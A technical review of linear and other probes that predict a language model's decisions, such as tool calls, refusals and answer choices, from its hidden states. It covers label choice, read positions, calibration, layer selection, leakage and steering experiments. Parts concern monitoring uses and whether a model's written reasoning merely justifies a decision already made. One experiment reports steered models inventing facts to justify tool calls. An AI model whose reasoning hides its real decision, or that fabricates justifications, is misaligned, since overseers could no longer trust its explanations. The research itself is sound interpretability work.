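# Predicting a language model's decisions from its hidden states: how the predictors work, how well calibrated they are, and why their performance varies

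## Hidden states, probes and what counts as predicting a decision

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. To make each prediction, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers that the user never sees. These numbers often carry information about what the model will do later in its output, such as whether it will call a tool like a calculator, refuse a request, decline to answer, or choose option B on a multiple-choice question. To extract that information, researchers train a probe, a much smaller program that takes the intermediate numbers as input and returns a probability that the model will take a given action.

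A probe that predicts refusals may give higher scores to the prompts the model refuses, but still estimate a 90 per cent chance of refusal where the model refuses 60 per cent of the time. It may also work on the kind of question in its training data and fail on other kinds. Much of the published evidence on how good the probabilities are concerns predictions of whether the model's answer will be correct, which are easy to mistake for predictions of its decision.

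### From prompt to hidden states

Models process text as tokens, strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to a token's vector. An attention block adds information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward block then adds an update computed from the token's own vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and attention can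 remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) works mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. In this model, the last token of a prompt has 29 hidden states, one from each layer plus the vector that enters the first layer, for a total of about 59,000 numbers.

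Forecasting is possible because the model computes the prompt's hidden states before it generates any of the answer. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) explains that each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the prompt's hidden states don't depend on the answer. The model computes them together in a single pass, called the prefill, then generates tokens one at a time. A probe works pre-generation if it takes its input at the end of the prefill, when the prompt's hidden states are final and the output is still empty. Such probes usually take the last token of the prompt, the only one whose hidden states can draw on the whole prompt.

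If the model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding), the prompt determines the entire output, and the model's hidden states together must contain enough information to determine any later decision. This makes it less surprising that forecasts succeed. A probe is interesting because it may get the same answer as running the model to the end, but from one vector and with one operation that takes little compute.

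### What a probe computes

In its commonest form a probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, followed by a logistic function. Take an invented model whose hidden states have three numbers instead of 2,048, and let the event be a call to a calculator. At the last token of some prompt the hidden state is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Training has given the probe the weights (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and a constant of −0.2. The sum is

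0.8 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) + (−1.2) × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Large negative sums give values near 0, a sum of zero gives 0.5, and large positive sums give values near 1. Here the result is a 0.62 probability of a calculator call. A second prompt with the hidden state (−0.5, 1.0, 1.5) gives a sum of −2.1 and a probability of 0.11.

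To train the probe, researchers run the model on many prompts, save a hidden state from each, and record whether the event happened (1) or not (0). An optimiser then adjusts the probe's weights to fit its probabilities to these records as closely as possible. The language model's weights don't change. For one full hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B, a probe of this kind has 2,049 adjustable numbers, compared with 1.7 billion in the model.

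The method comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A layer cannot add information about the input that earlier layers did not have, yet Alain and Bengio found that probes at deeper layers did better. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, a probe at the input mislabelled 99 per cent of held-out images, while one at the deepest layer they probed mislabelled 31 per cent. The deeper layers had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph.

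A successful probe therefore shows that the information is there in an accessible form. Kazei points out that whether the model uses that information is a separate question.

### What counts as a decision

For these forecasts, a decision is an outcome that an observer can read off the model's behaviour, such as whether it called a tool, refused a request, or chose A or B. The word doesn't imply deliberation or intent. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) concentrate on behaviour that can be inferred from the output text, so they don't need to label it manually. Refusals are less clear-cut. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses a vote of four guardrail classifiers, programs that screen text for safety, to label each final response as refusal or compliance. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B itself sort the answers into correct, wrong and refusal. In both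 cases, any classification mistakes become errors in the labels.

A probe's prediction is more of a forecast the further ahead the decision lies. If the first output token opens a tool call, the model's own next-token probabilities already contain the forecast, and a probe on the last layer adds little to them. Kazei's refusal probe for Qwen3-1.7B is close to this case. It performs best at the deepest layer, one matrix multiplication away from the first output token, and Kazei concludes that the direction it finds governs how the reply opens.

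Ashok and May predict an answer further in advance. They ask Llama 3.1 8B whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or resorb it, and prompt it to explain before it answers. The explanation begins with words that would suit either option, and the model gives its answer, the letter B, only at the end. Their probe predicts the letter from the hidden state at layer 18 of 32 on the prompt's final colon, before the model has written any of the explanation.

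### What the model will do, whether it will be right, and what it ought to do

Suppose a model with access to a calculator is asked "What is 4,817 × 362?" A decision probe predicts whether the model will call the calculator, and a correctness probe predicts whether its final answer will be right (1,743,754). Whether the model should call the calculator is a third question, which depends on how reliably it multiplies unaided. Answering that question requires an external standard, such as an answer key that specifies the right behaviour.

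The benchmark *When2Call* (2025) offers four kinds of response to each question: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, or saying that one cannot answer. By design, a direct answer is always wrong. A model's score measures how well it chooses among these responses, whereas a decision probe trained on the same questions has to predict the model's choice, whether good or bad. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) took prompts from this benchmark and sorted them by what the model did with them.

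The best evidence that needing a tool and calling it are different targets is from Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without tools. If a model failed a problem even once, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. Then they made the calculator available and recorded whether the model called it. Depending on the model, need and action didn't match on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the problems, and on 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of questions in a second, factual dataset. The type of mismatch also varied. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2 per cent of problems, while Llama 3.2 3B left out a necessary one on 39.0 per cent. A perfect predictor of that Llama model's need would do worse than chance at predicting its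 calls on arithmetic, getting 54 per cent of them wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also trained one probe for need and another for the call, on the same hidden states. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and in the late layers at the last prompt token the two directions were nearly at right angles. They took this as a sign that the model's assessment of need is decoupled from its action. The behavioural counts are firmer evidence than the angle, because directions can lie far apart and still have much the same effect. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, and pushing the hidden states along any one of them turned most wrong answers into the opening of a refusal.

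Correctness can also be harder to forecast than behaviour. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probe distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best predictor built from features of the question alone. A correctness probe on the same model's hidden states gained 2.4 points, which is within the noise. Ashok and May's probes could often forecast which option a model would choose, but not whether that choice would be wrong. They explain that forecasting errors takes knowledge the model itself lacks. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, forecast correctness on trivia questions in six models before the models generated an answer. They used only open-ended questions, since a lucky guess at a multiple-choice question counts as correct, and this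 may account for part of the difference. Their scores also tracked which questions drew an "I don't know", so a correctness probe can pick up some information about a decision without being trained to.

You can't infer what a probe predicts from its general subject. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) is about tool calls, but it uses correctness probes, which read the last token of a call the model has already written and are labeled by whether that call is correct. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that either intervene or abstain. It trains "decision probes" to predict that choice and "type probes" to predict the kind of situation in the prompt, using the same activations and training recipe for both and changing only the labels.

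### How the subject developed, and what the forecasts are for

Early work predicted things other than a model's decisions. In 2016, Alain and Bengio used their probes to recover the class of an image, though they noted that any other label would work. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output, at the question's last token, to predict the share that were right. When their largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, this output gave an 18 per cent chance that the model knew the answer, and 78 per cent when the relevant Wikipedia article came before the question. They retrained the whole model along with the extra output, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023)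 left the model frozen and trained a small neural network on its hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. On topics absent from the training data, the network was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. It classified statements the model had already been given, whereas Ashok and May predicted behaviour that the model had not yet produced. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied that idea to tool calls by models that reason in writing first.

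Such forecasts can save computation. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning before the final answer, and every token takes another pass through the network. When a probe was confident, Ashok and May used its answer and skipped the generation. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65 per cent on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The same probes can also give early warning, for instance that a reply will break a required format or that the model will abstain.

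Esakkiraja and colleagues had a more theoretical motive: they wanted to know whether a reasoning model's written deliberation produces its choice or comes after it. If a probe can predict the tool call before the model writes any reasoning, the reasoning may partly be a justification of a choice already made. This inference could be wrong, because a prompt can make one outcome very likely even when the model still reaches it through reasoning.

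These uses ask different things of a probe. Flagging the riskiest prompts for review takes only a good ranking, whereas skipping generation whenever the probability exceeds 90 per cent takes probabilities that can bear their face value. Researchers mostly report three scores:

- ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.
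- Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, over groups of predictions.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, coded 0 or 1.

ROC-AUC depends only on ranking, so halving every probability a probe gives would not change it, but could make the other two measures much worse.

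## Building the predictor: labels, reading position and classifier

Suppose a model receives an arithmetic problem and a description of a calculator, and we want a probe that predicts whether it will call the calculator. We have to decide what counts as a call, which hidden state to save, and what kind of classifier to fit. Each choice affects what the probe's score means, and a few common shortcuts can make a useless probe look good.

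### Recording what the model does

The labels come from running the model and checking its output. Tool calls are fairly easy to check because models write them in a fixed format that often opens with a special token, but ambiguous cases still need a labelling rule. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, and two Llama models then kept announcing calls without writing a valid one. These cases count as no call if the label is "wrote a valid call", but as calls if a judge goes by the stated intention.

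The simplest procedure is one greedy run per prompt, which gives a reproducible 1 or 0. Cheng and colleagues labelled calls this way. But many deployed models pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a call on one run and a direct answer on the next. The thing to predict is then a probability, which K sampled runs can estimate:

p̂(x) = (1/K) × (number of the K runs on prompt x that call the tool)

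If the model calls the calculator in 7 of 10 runs, the estimated probability of a call is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. Fifty runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.06 but take five times as much compute.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used this estimator for correctness, counting right answers instead of calls. They ran small models 50 times per problem, but limited compute allowed only 5 runs for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They also tried yes/no labels, such as whether the greedy answer or the most common of five sampled answers was right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their probe averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.84 on the greedy label and 0.76 on the majority label, and they suggest that deterministic generation gives a less noisy target. The results by dataset give little support for this explanation. On MATH, with 5,000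 test problems, the two scores were 0.837 and 0.838, and most of the gap came from a competition dataset with 30 test problems. It seems safer to choose the label based on how the model will run in practice.

An estimate from K runs is also specific to the point where the runs start. If a probe reads a hidden state halfway through the reasoning, restarting the model K times from that point gives the matching probability estimate.

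Labels also depend on the exact prompt. When Cheng and colleagues had models first answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary and then solve the problem, 18 to 49 per cent of the decisions about whether to call a tool changed, depending on the model and dataset.

### Gold labels, need and action

Using a benchmark's existing labels avoids running the model to find out what it decides, but those labels record the correct decision, which may differ from the model's. The *When2Call* benchmark, for example, labels a tool call as correct for about 57 per cent of its test questions. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict the benchmark's labels rather than the model's decisions.

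*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched each request to a tool using the model's hidden state and scored the match against the dataset's label, not the model's own call. For Gemma and Llama base models, which have had no instruction training, this method often picked the right tool even though the models were poor at writing the call. The hidden state may have reflected only what the request was about, since a text baseline that saw just the request did about as well.

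Cheng and colleagues train separate probes for need and action, so the two can be compared directly. Their rule for need is strict, because a problem counts as needing the tool if the model fails it even once in ten unaided runs. A model that solves a problem 95 per cent of the time has only a 60 per cent chance of solving it ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰), so the problem has a 40 per cent chance of being labelled as needing the tool. More runs give the model more chances to fail, which raises the share of problems with this label. Averaged over four models, the share for arithmetic problems was 26.2 per cent with five runs, 32.0 with ten and 34.7 with fifteen.

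The action was easier to predict than the need. Cheng and colleagues scored both probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. In Llama 3.1 70B, they tried every layer at each of the last five prompt tokens. On arithmetic, the action probe reached 0.4 at 99 per cent of these layer and token combinations, and the need probe at 86 per cent. On factual questions, the action probe reached 0.4 at 90 per cent and the need probe at 40 per cent. Their explanation is that a sum's difficulty is visible in the prompt, while the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether the model knows the answer.

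For each problem, they also compared the actual need for a tool with the need probe's output, and that output with the model's action. Most mismatches were between the probe's output and the action, and they conclude that models recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it. But the probe was trained on the need labels, so when its output is correct, any mismatch between the need and the action must also be a mismatch between the output and the action.

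In a more informative experiment on held-out problems, Cheng and colleagues forced a call when the need probe predicted need and blocked calls otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, the mismatch between need and action fell from 38 to 15 per cent. Never calling the calculator would have left it at about 41 per cent, so the probe's predictions were useful. For Qwen3-8B the mismatch fell from 42 to 9 per cent, but that model needed the calculator on only 14 per cent of problems, so removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement.

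Sun and colleagues' probe also predicts whether a model needs tools. They labelled each task by whether the model failed it without tools, and report a ROC-AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Predicting whether a model will call a tool requires different labels, because a model may call tools even on easy tasks. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the six, made 864 tool calls on 750 of them.

### Where to take the hidden state

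In a chat model, the last prompt token is rarely a word the user typed, because the chat template adds a marker to close the user's turn and another to open the assistant's. These tokens are the same for every prompt, but their hidden states differ because attention has brought in information from the question. Some templates for reasoning models also open the reasoning section, so the last prompt token comes just before the chain of thought.

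No template position is best in every case. Lugoloobi and colleagues treated the position as a setting to choose. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best correctness probe used the hidden state four tokens before the end of the prompt on three datasets and one token before the end on a fourth.

For models that reason in writing, Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate tool-call probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token, through points such as 5 and 75 per cent of the reasoning, to the first token after it. They let the model finish, then passed the whole text through it once and extracted the hidden states at those positions. Later tokens can't have changed these states. A live system can't use the percentages directly, because the length of the reasoning is unknown until it ends.

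Replaying text also assumes that the replay matches the original run. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the responses of Llama 3.3 70B came from a commercial host and the hidden states from a separate copy of the model. As a check, the study regenerated 50 responses on the copy, and 48 kept their label. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, reports that the probing pipeline duplicated the start-of-text token, an error that can be enough to change a conclusion.

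A probe that reads a late position can end up detecting a decision the model has already written down. The first token after the reasoning may be the one that opens the tool call, and slightly earlier the model may have just written that it will use the calculator. *Why2Speak* tested models that choose between intervening and abstaining. A decision probe scored 0.64 to 0.68 up to three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* concludes that the decision forms late, but also warns that hidden states taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the written explanation. Either could account for the jump in score.

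A subtler leak can occur in the middle of the reasoning. Suppose the model is about to write "I could use the calculator, but these numbers are small." Just before the word "calculator", the hidden state carries strong information about that word, so a probe may predict a call when the model is only about to mention the tool. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies this problem for answer options. It trains a second probe at the same position to predict which option the model will mention next, then checks that the signal for the final answer remains after comparison with the second probe.

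### Fitting the classifier

Logistic regression is the standard choice. Write hᵢ for the hidden state of prompt i, yᵢ for its label, and pᵢ for the probability that the probe gives. Training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the average penalty for wrong probabilities. The invented probe from the previous section gave one prompt a 0.62 chance of a calculator call and another 0.11. If the model calls the calculator only on the first prompt, the penalties are 0.47 and 0.12. If it calls the calculator only on the second, they are 0.97 and 2.22, because confident mistakes are penalized more. When calls are rare, some recipes give them more weight in the average, which raises the probabilities the probe gives.

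The same formula also works when the label is a fraction, such as 0.7 from ten sampled runs. The penalty for that prompt is smallest when the probe also gives 0.7. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead fitted their success rates with ridge regression, which minimises squared error and can give outputs below 0 or above 1.

The second part, the L2 penalty, is λ times the sum of the squared weights. It discourages large weights on accidental patterns in the training data. A larger λ pushes the weights closer to zero. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.001 and 10,000.

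**Difference of class means.** This method averages the hidden states of the prompts that led to a call, averages those that didn't, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | call) − mean(h | no call)

A new prompt's score is the weighted sum v·h. This method needs no optimisation, which helps when examples are scarce. *From Behavior to Mechanism* predicted whether Llama 3.3 70B would ask a clarifying question instead of answering, using directions computed from two separate halves of 100 prompts. The two mean-difference directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, while two directions from a ridge-type fit had only 0.29. The two methods predicted about equally well, so the advantage of the mean difference was stability. Wu and colleagues needed only two or three example requests per tool for a related method, and a fitted linear classifier beat it on just one of five models, by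 at most four points. The drawback is that turning v·h into a probability requires a further fit.

A **two-layer network** can represent rules that a weighted sum can't, such as "one of these features, but not both". Lugoloobi and colleagues used one with 256 hidden units. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a network of that size has about 525,000 adjustable weights, compared with 2,049 for a weighted sum.

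Their evidence for the network is weak. It rarely helped predict correctness under ordinary decoding. It did better for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.76 against 0.64 for the linear probe. They infer that long reasoning leaves the signal in a nonlinear form. But the network did worse on both large datasets, MATH (0.82 against 0.86) and GSM8K (0.61 against 0.68). The whole gain came from the competition dataset, which has 30 test problems, and the model probably failed only one or two of them.

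**Attention pooling.** Sometimes the useful evidence could be anywhere in a long transcript. An attention probe learns a query vector q that decides how much each token counts, along with the usual weights w:

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

score = Σₜ αₜ (w·hₜ) + b

The α values add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average over tokens. Later tokens carry information from earlier ones in compressed form, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling can recover information that no single position retains. Because training starts from random values, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains three such probes and averages their scores.

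An attention probe gives a telling token less weight as the input gets longer. Suppose one such token has q·h = 4 and all others have 0. It gets 74 per cent of the weight in a 20-token prompt, but only 1 per cent in a 5,000-token transcript. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that attention probes also raise too many false alarms on long inputs, and replaced the weighted average with the highest-scoring token. For one arithmetic question and one calculator, the last prompt token is the natural place to start. Pooling makes more sense for an agent with a long history, provided the pool includes only tokens from before the tool call.

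### Thousands of inputs and few examples

With more inputs than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones, so its training accuracy doesn't show whether it can predict new decisions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 100 prompts and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. Sun and colleagues concatenated the hidden states of all layers, which gives more than 57,000 inputs for Qwen3-1.7B, and trained on 900 tasks. They used an L2 penalty and tested on 2,250 other tasks.

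As a further check, *From Behavior to Mechanism* shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the entire procedure each time, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onward, the real labels gave a better held-out score than all 200 shuffled versions.

Even a good held-out score can mean little if the two groups differ in many ways at once. Yen changed a year in each of a set of biographies, had a model break them into separate claims, and checked whether it copied the false year or restored the true one. The model copied 62 times and restored 108 times. Random directions had ROC-AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91 at the last layer, so an AUC of 0.85 there would not be evidence of anything. Comparing a probe with random directions takes almost no compute and is worth doing whenever the dataset is small and built from templates.

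The number of training examples a probe needs depends on what it predicts. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise properties of conversations rather than upcoming decisions. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350. Within any one kind of conversation, about ten examples produced half of the possible gain. The instruction probes needed more examples because training on one kind of conversation helped little with the others. If the same holds for tool calls, a few problems for each of many tools will improve a probe more than hundreds of problems for the calculator alone.

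### Choosing a layer without flattering the result

Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they try many. Reporting the best layer's score on the same data used to choose it tends to inflate the score. Suppose 28 layers all have a true ROC-AUC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.03. The best of the 28 will score about 0.76 on average. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, so their errors aren't independent and the inflation is usually smaller.

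*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, picking the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had appeared better than the output turned out to be worse. Using separate data can also make a negligible difference. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested correctness probes on two language models and found that choosing one probe setting on separate data changed the score by 0.005 in one model and raised it in the other.

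Esakkiraja and colleagues chose their best layer by comparing layers with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They don't describe using separate data to choose the layer, so their peak scores may be slightly too high. This is unlikely to change their main finding, because the scores are above 0.90 in every setting.

Validation data can also mislead when there is little of it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the best correctness probe for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning scored 0.761 on validation but 0.286 on test, worse than guessing, on the small competition dataset. On MATH, the same procedure gave 0.850 on validation and 0.860 on test. *PRISM* (2026) probes tool-calling models for unsafe actions. For one model, its validation set had only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios, so choosing a layer on that set is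 close to picking one at random.

### Splitting the data

When examples come in related groups, each group needs to stay on one side of the split between training and test data. Yen's training data held two versions of each question with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in training and the other in the test, and at one layer the probe got only 24 per cent of test cases right, because it gave test cases the labels of their near-copies. Keeping the versions together raised this to 56 per cent. More often, related examples share a label, and leakage then makes the score too high. Sometimes grouping makes no difference, but the only way to find out is to try it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), it changed scores for detecting errors in reasoning by at most 0.003 in two models.

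All 4,000 problems in Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic data come from 13 templates. If every template appears in both training and test sets, the test score measures how well the predictor handles new numbers in familiar formats. Testing it on new formats requires keeping whole templates out of training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) similarly holds out entire code repositories to test probes that predict success on software tasks.

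For the calculator probe, a clean procedure would go as follows:

1. Put all variants of a problem, and ideally all problems from one template, in the same group. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test.
2. Fit the probes on the training set. If the inputs need rescaling, compute the means and spreads from the training set alone.
3. Use the validation set to choose the layer, token position, type of classifier and λ.
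4. Score the chosen probe once on the test set, and report how many calls and non-calls it contains.

With only about a hundred prompts, fixed training, validation and test sets are too small. Researchers usually use nested cross-validation instead. They choose the settings in an inner round of splits, then score them in an outer round on data that the inner round didn't use.

### What a successful linear probe shows

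A good score on a clean test shows that information about the upcoming tool call can be read from the hidden states. It doesn't establish that the model has a dedicated "call the calculator" direction, or that it uses this information to make its decision.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* to show that a probe can read out many things a network was never organised around, if the network's features are rich enough. They fed points with two coordinates through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. Yet the coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the network's features, compared with 99 per cent in a trained network of the same design. Their experiments used simulated data and vision models,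 but the argument applies to any wide network.

Intervening on the hidden states can test whether the model uses the information. Cheng and colleagues pushed hidden states along the action probe's direction in cases where call and need disagreed. This reversed the decision in at least 94 per cent of arithmetic cases and in 66 to 99 per cent of factual ones. They could not run the same test on the need probe, because no output directly shows the model's internal estimate of need. A complementary test is to remove a direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, this cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore affected the behaviour, although the model still asked some clarifying questions without it.

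A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The hidden states may encode the information nonlinearly, at another token, or too faintly for the probe to learn from the available examples. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* recommends first testing whether the probe can detect an artificial signal of known strength added to the hidden states. If it can't, its failure to find a decision is only weak evidence that the decision is absent.

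## Which decisions can be predicted, and how early

Before a model that reasons in writing has written anything, a probe can often predict from the prompt's hidden states whether the model will call a tool, or which option it will pick on an easy exam question. Predictions of its answers to hard questions, and of whether its reply will be harmful, are less accurate at first and improve as the reasoning proceeds.

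### Tool calls before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded whether two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, called a tool on prompts from two benchmarks, *When2Call* and a set they assembled from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The BFCL set mixes simple requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none can.

Just before the first reasoning token, the probe on the best layer had a ROC-AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The score fell when the model was about 5 per cent of the way through its reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same pattern.

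The probe before the reasoning and the probe at its last token made the same prediction on more than 80 per cent of prompts, and the late probe almost always matched what the model then did. Some of the agreement between the two probes would arise by chance. If each predicted a tool call on 57 per cent of prompts, the share in *When2Call*'s own labels, their predictions would match 51 per cent of the time even if they were unrelated. The early probe's agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B.

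None of these results show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no expected calibration error, Brier score or calibration curve. They give a few individual probabilities, including 0.9992 for a request to find a hair salon and 0.0000000075 for a question that none of the tools could answer. A few thousand prompts per benchmark are too few to check whether tool calls with a probability that low really happen that rarely.

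They attribute the early dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. The dip could also come from which token the probe reads. The last prompt token is the same template marker for every prompt, but the token 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning can be any word. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied a harmfulness probe to every token of the reasoning, and its single-token score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The end of the reasoning is a fixed marker again, which would explain the recovery. A probe that pools all the tokens so far could help distinguish the two explanations.

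The hidden state at the last prompt token also partly predicts which tool the model will name. To check whether this state reflects more than the topic of the request, Wu and colleagues kept each of 15 requests fixed and deleted the requested tool from the list. When the model named a different listed tool instead, the hidden state computed after the deletion predicted the replacement better than the one computed before it. At the last layer, exactly one of the two states gave the right prediction in 21 cases, and in 18 of them it was the state computed after the deletion. The hidden state therefore reflects the available tools as well as the request, but the signal is modest. For Llama 3.1 8B, it identified 5 of 13 replacements at one of the layers tested, compared with about one expected by chance.

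### Steering as a causal test

Pushing hidden states along a direction to see whether the behaviour changes, as Cheng and colleagues did, is known as steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues added a multiple of v, the difference of class means (calls minus non-calls) at the last position before the reasoning:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, this moves the average no-call state exactly onto the average call state. A negative α pushes the other way. They used much stronger pushes, with α up to 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the hidden states are much larger. Each test used 100 held-out prompts on which the unsteered model had done the opposite. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, these shares of decisions flipped:

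| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, *When2Call* | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, *When2Call* | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Stronger pushes generally flipped more decisions, but suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on *When2Call* flipped about 10 per cent at every strength. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction that separates true from false in an unrelated logic dataset. This flipped no decisions, so the other flips don't come from simply disturbing the model.

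The model's written reasoning tended to support the decision that steering pushed it toward. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the steered responses differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on *When2Call*, and judged that 53 of these rested on invented facts, default values or user intentions.

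These experiments don't isolate the effect of a push before the reasoning begins. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed v from the pre-reasoning states but kept adding it while the model generated text, so some flips may come from pushes close to the decision itself. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning. On *When2Call*, the strongest push induced calls on 62 per cent of prompts with reasoning and 29 per cent without. This difference suggests that the reasoning affects the choice, but it could also arise because reasoning gives the push more tokens to act on.

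The decisions that flipped were probably close to begin with. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the model had originally reasoned for longer on the prompts that flipped than on those that didn't. For calls induced in Qwen3-4B on *When2Call*, the original reasoning averaged 420 tokens on prompts that flipped and 158 on the others.

Another problem is that v captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts. Prompts that lead to calls usually come with a suitable tool and the details it needs. Part of v may therefore represent "a suitable tool is available", and pushing the hidden state along v would produce calls by changing how the model represents the situation. The "Baby Shark" reasoning, which treats the volume control as relevant, fits this interpretation.

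Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, reduced this problem by changing a single word in the prompt. They studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, so its first output token shows whether it is calling a tool. The model often called a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code, but often replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same code. They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which swapping the verb changed whether the first token began a tool call, and set aside 200 of those pairs for testing.

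They first used activation patching, running the "discuss" prompt, replacing one of its hidden states with the matching one from the "write" prompt, and letting the model continue. The replacement affected the decision at the verb in early layers and at the last prompt token in later layers, so the information had moved to that token. At layer 24, replacing only the last token's hidden state produced a tool call on every held-out pair. Patching inserts a state that the model produces naturally, unlike adding twelve times the average difference.

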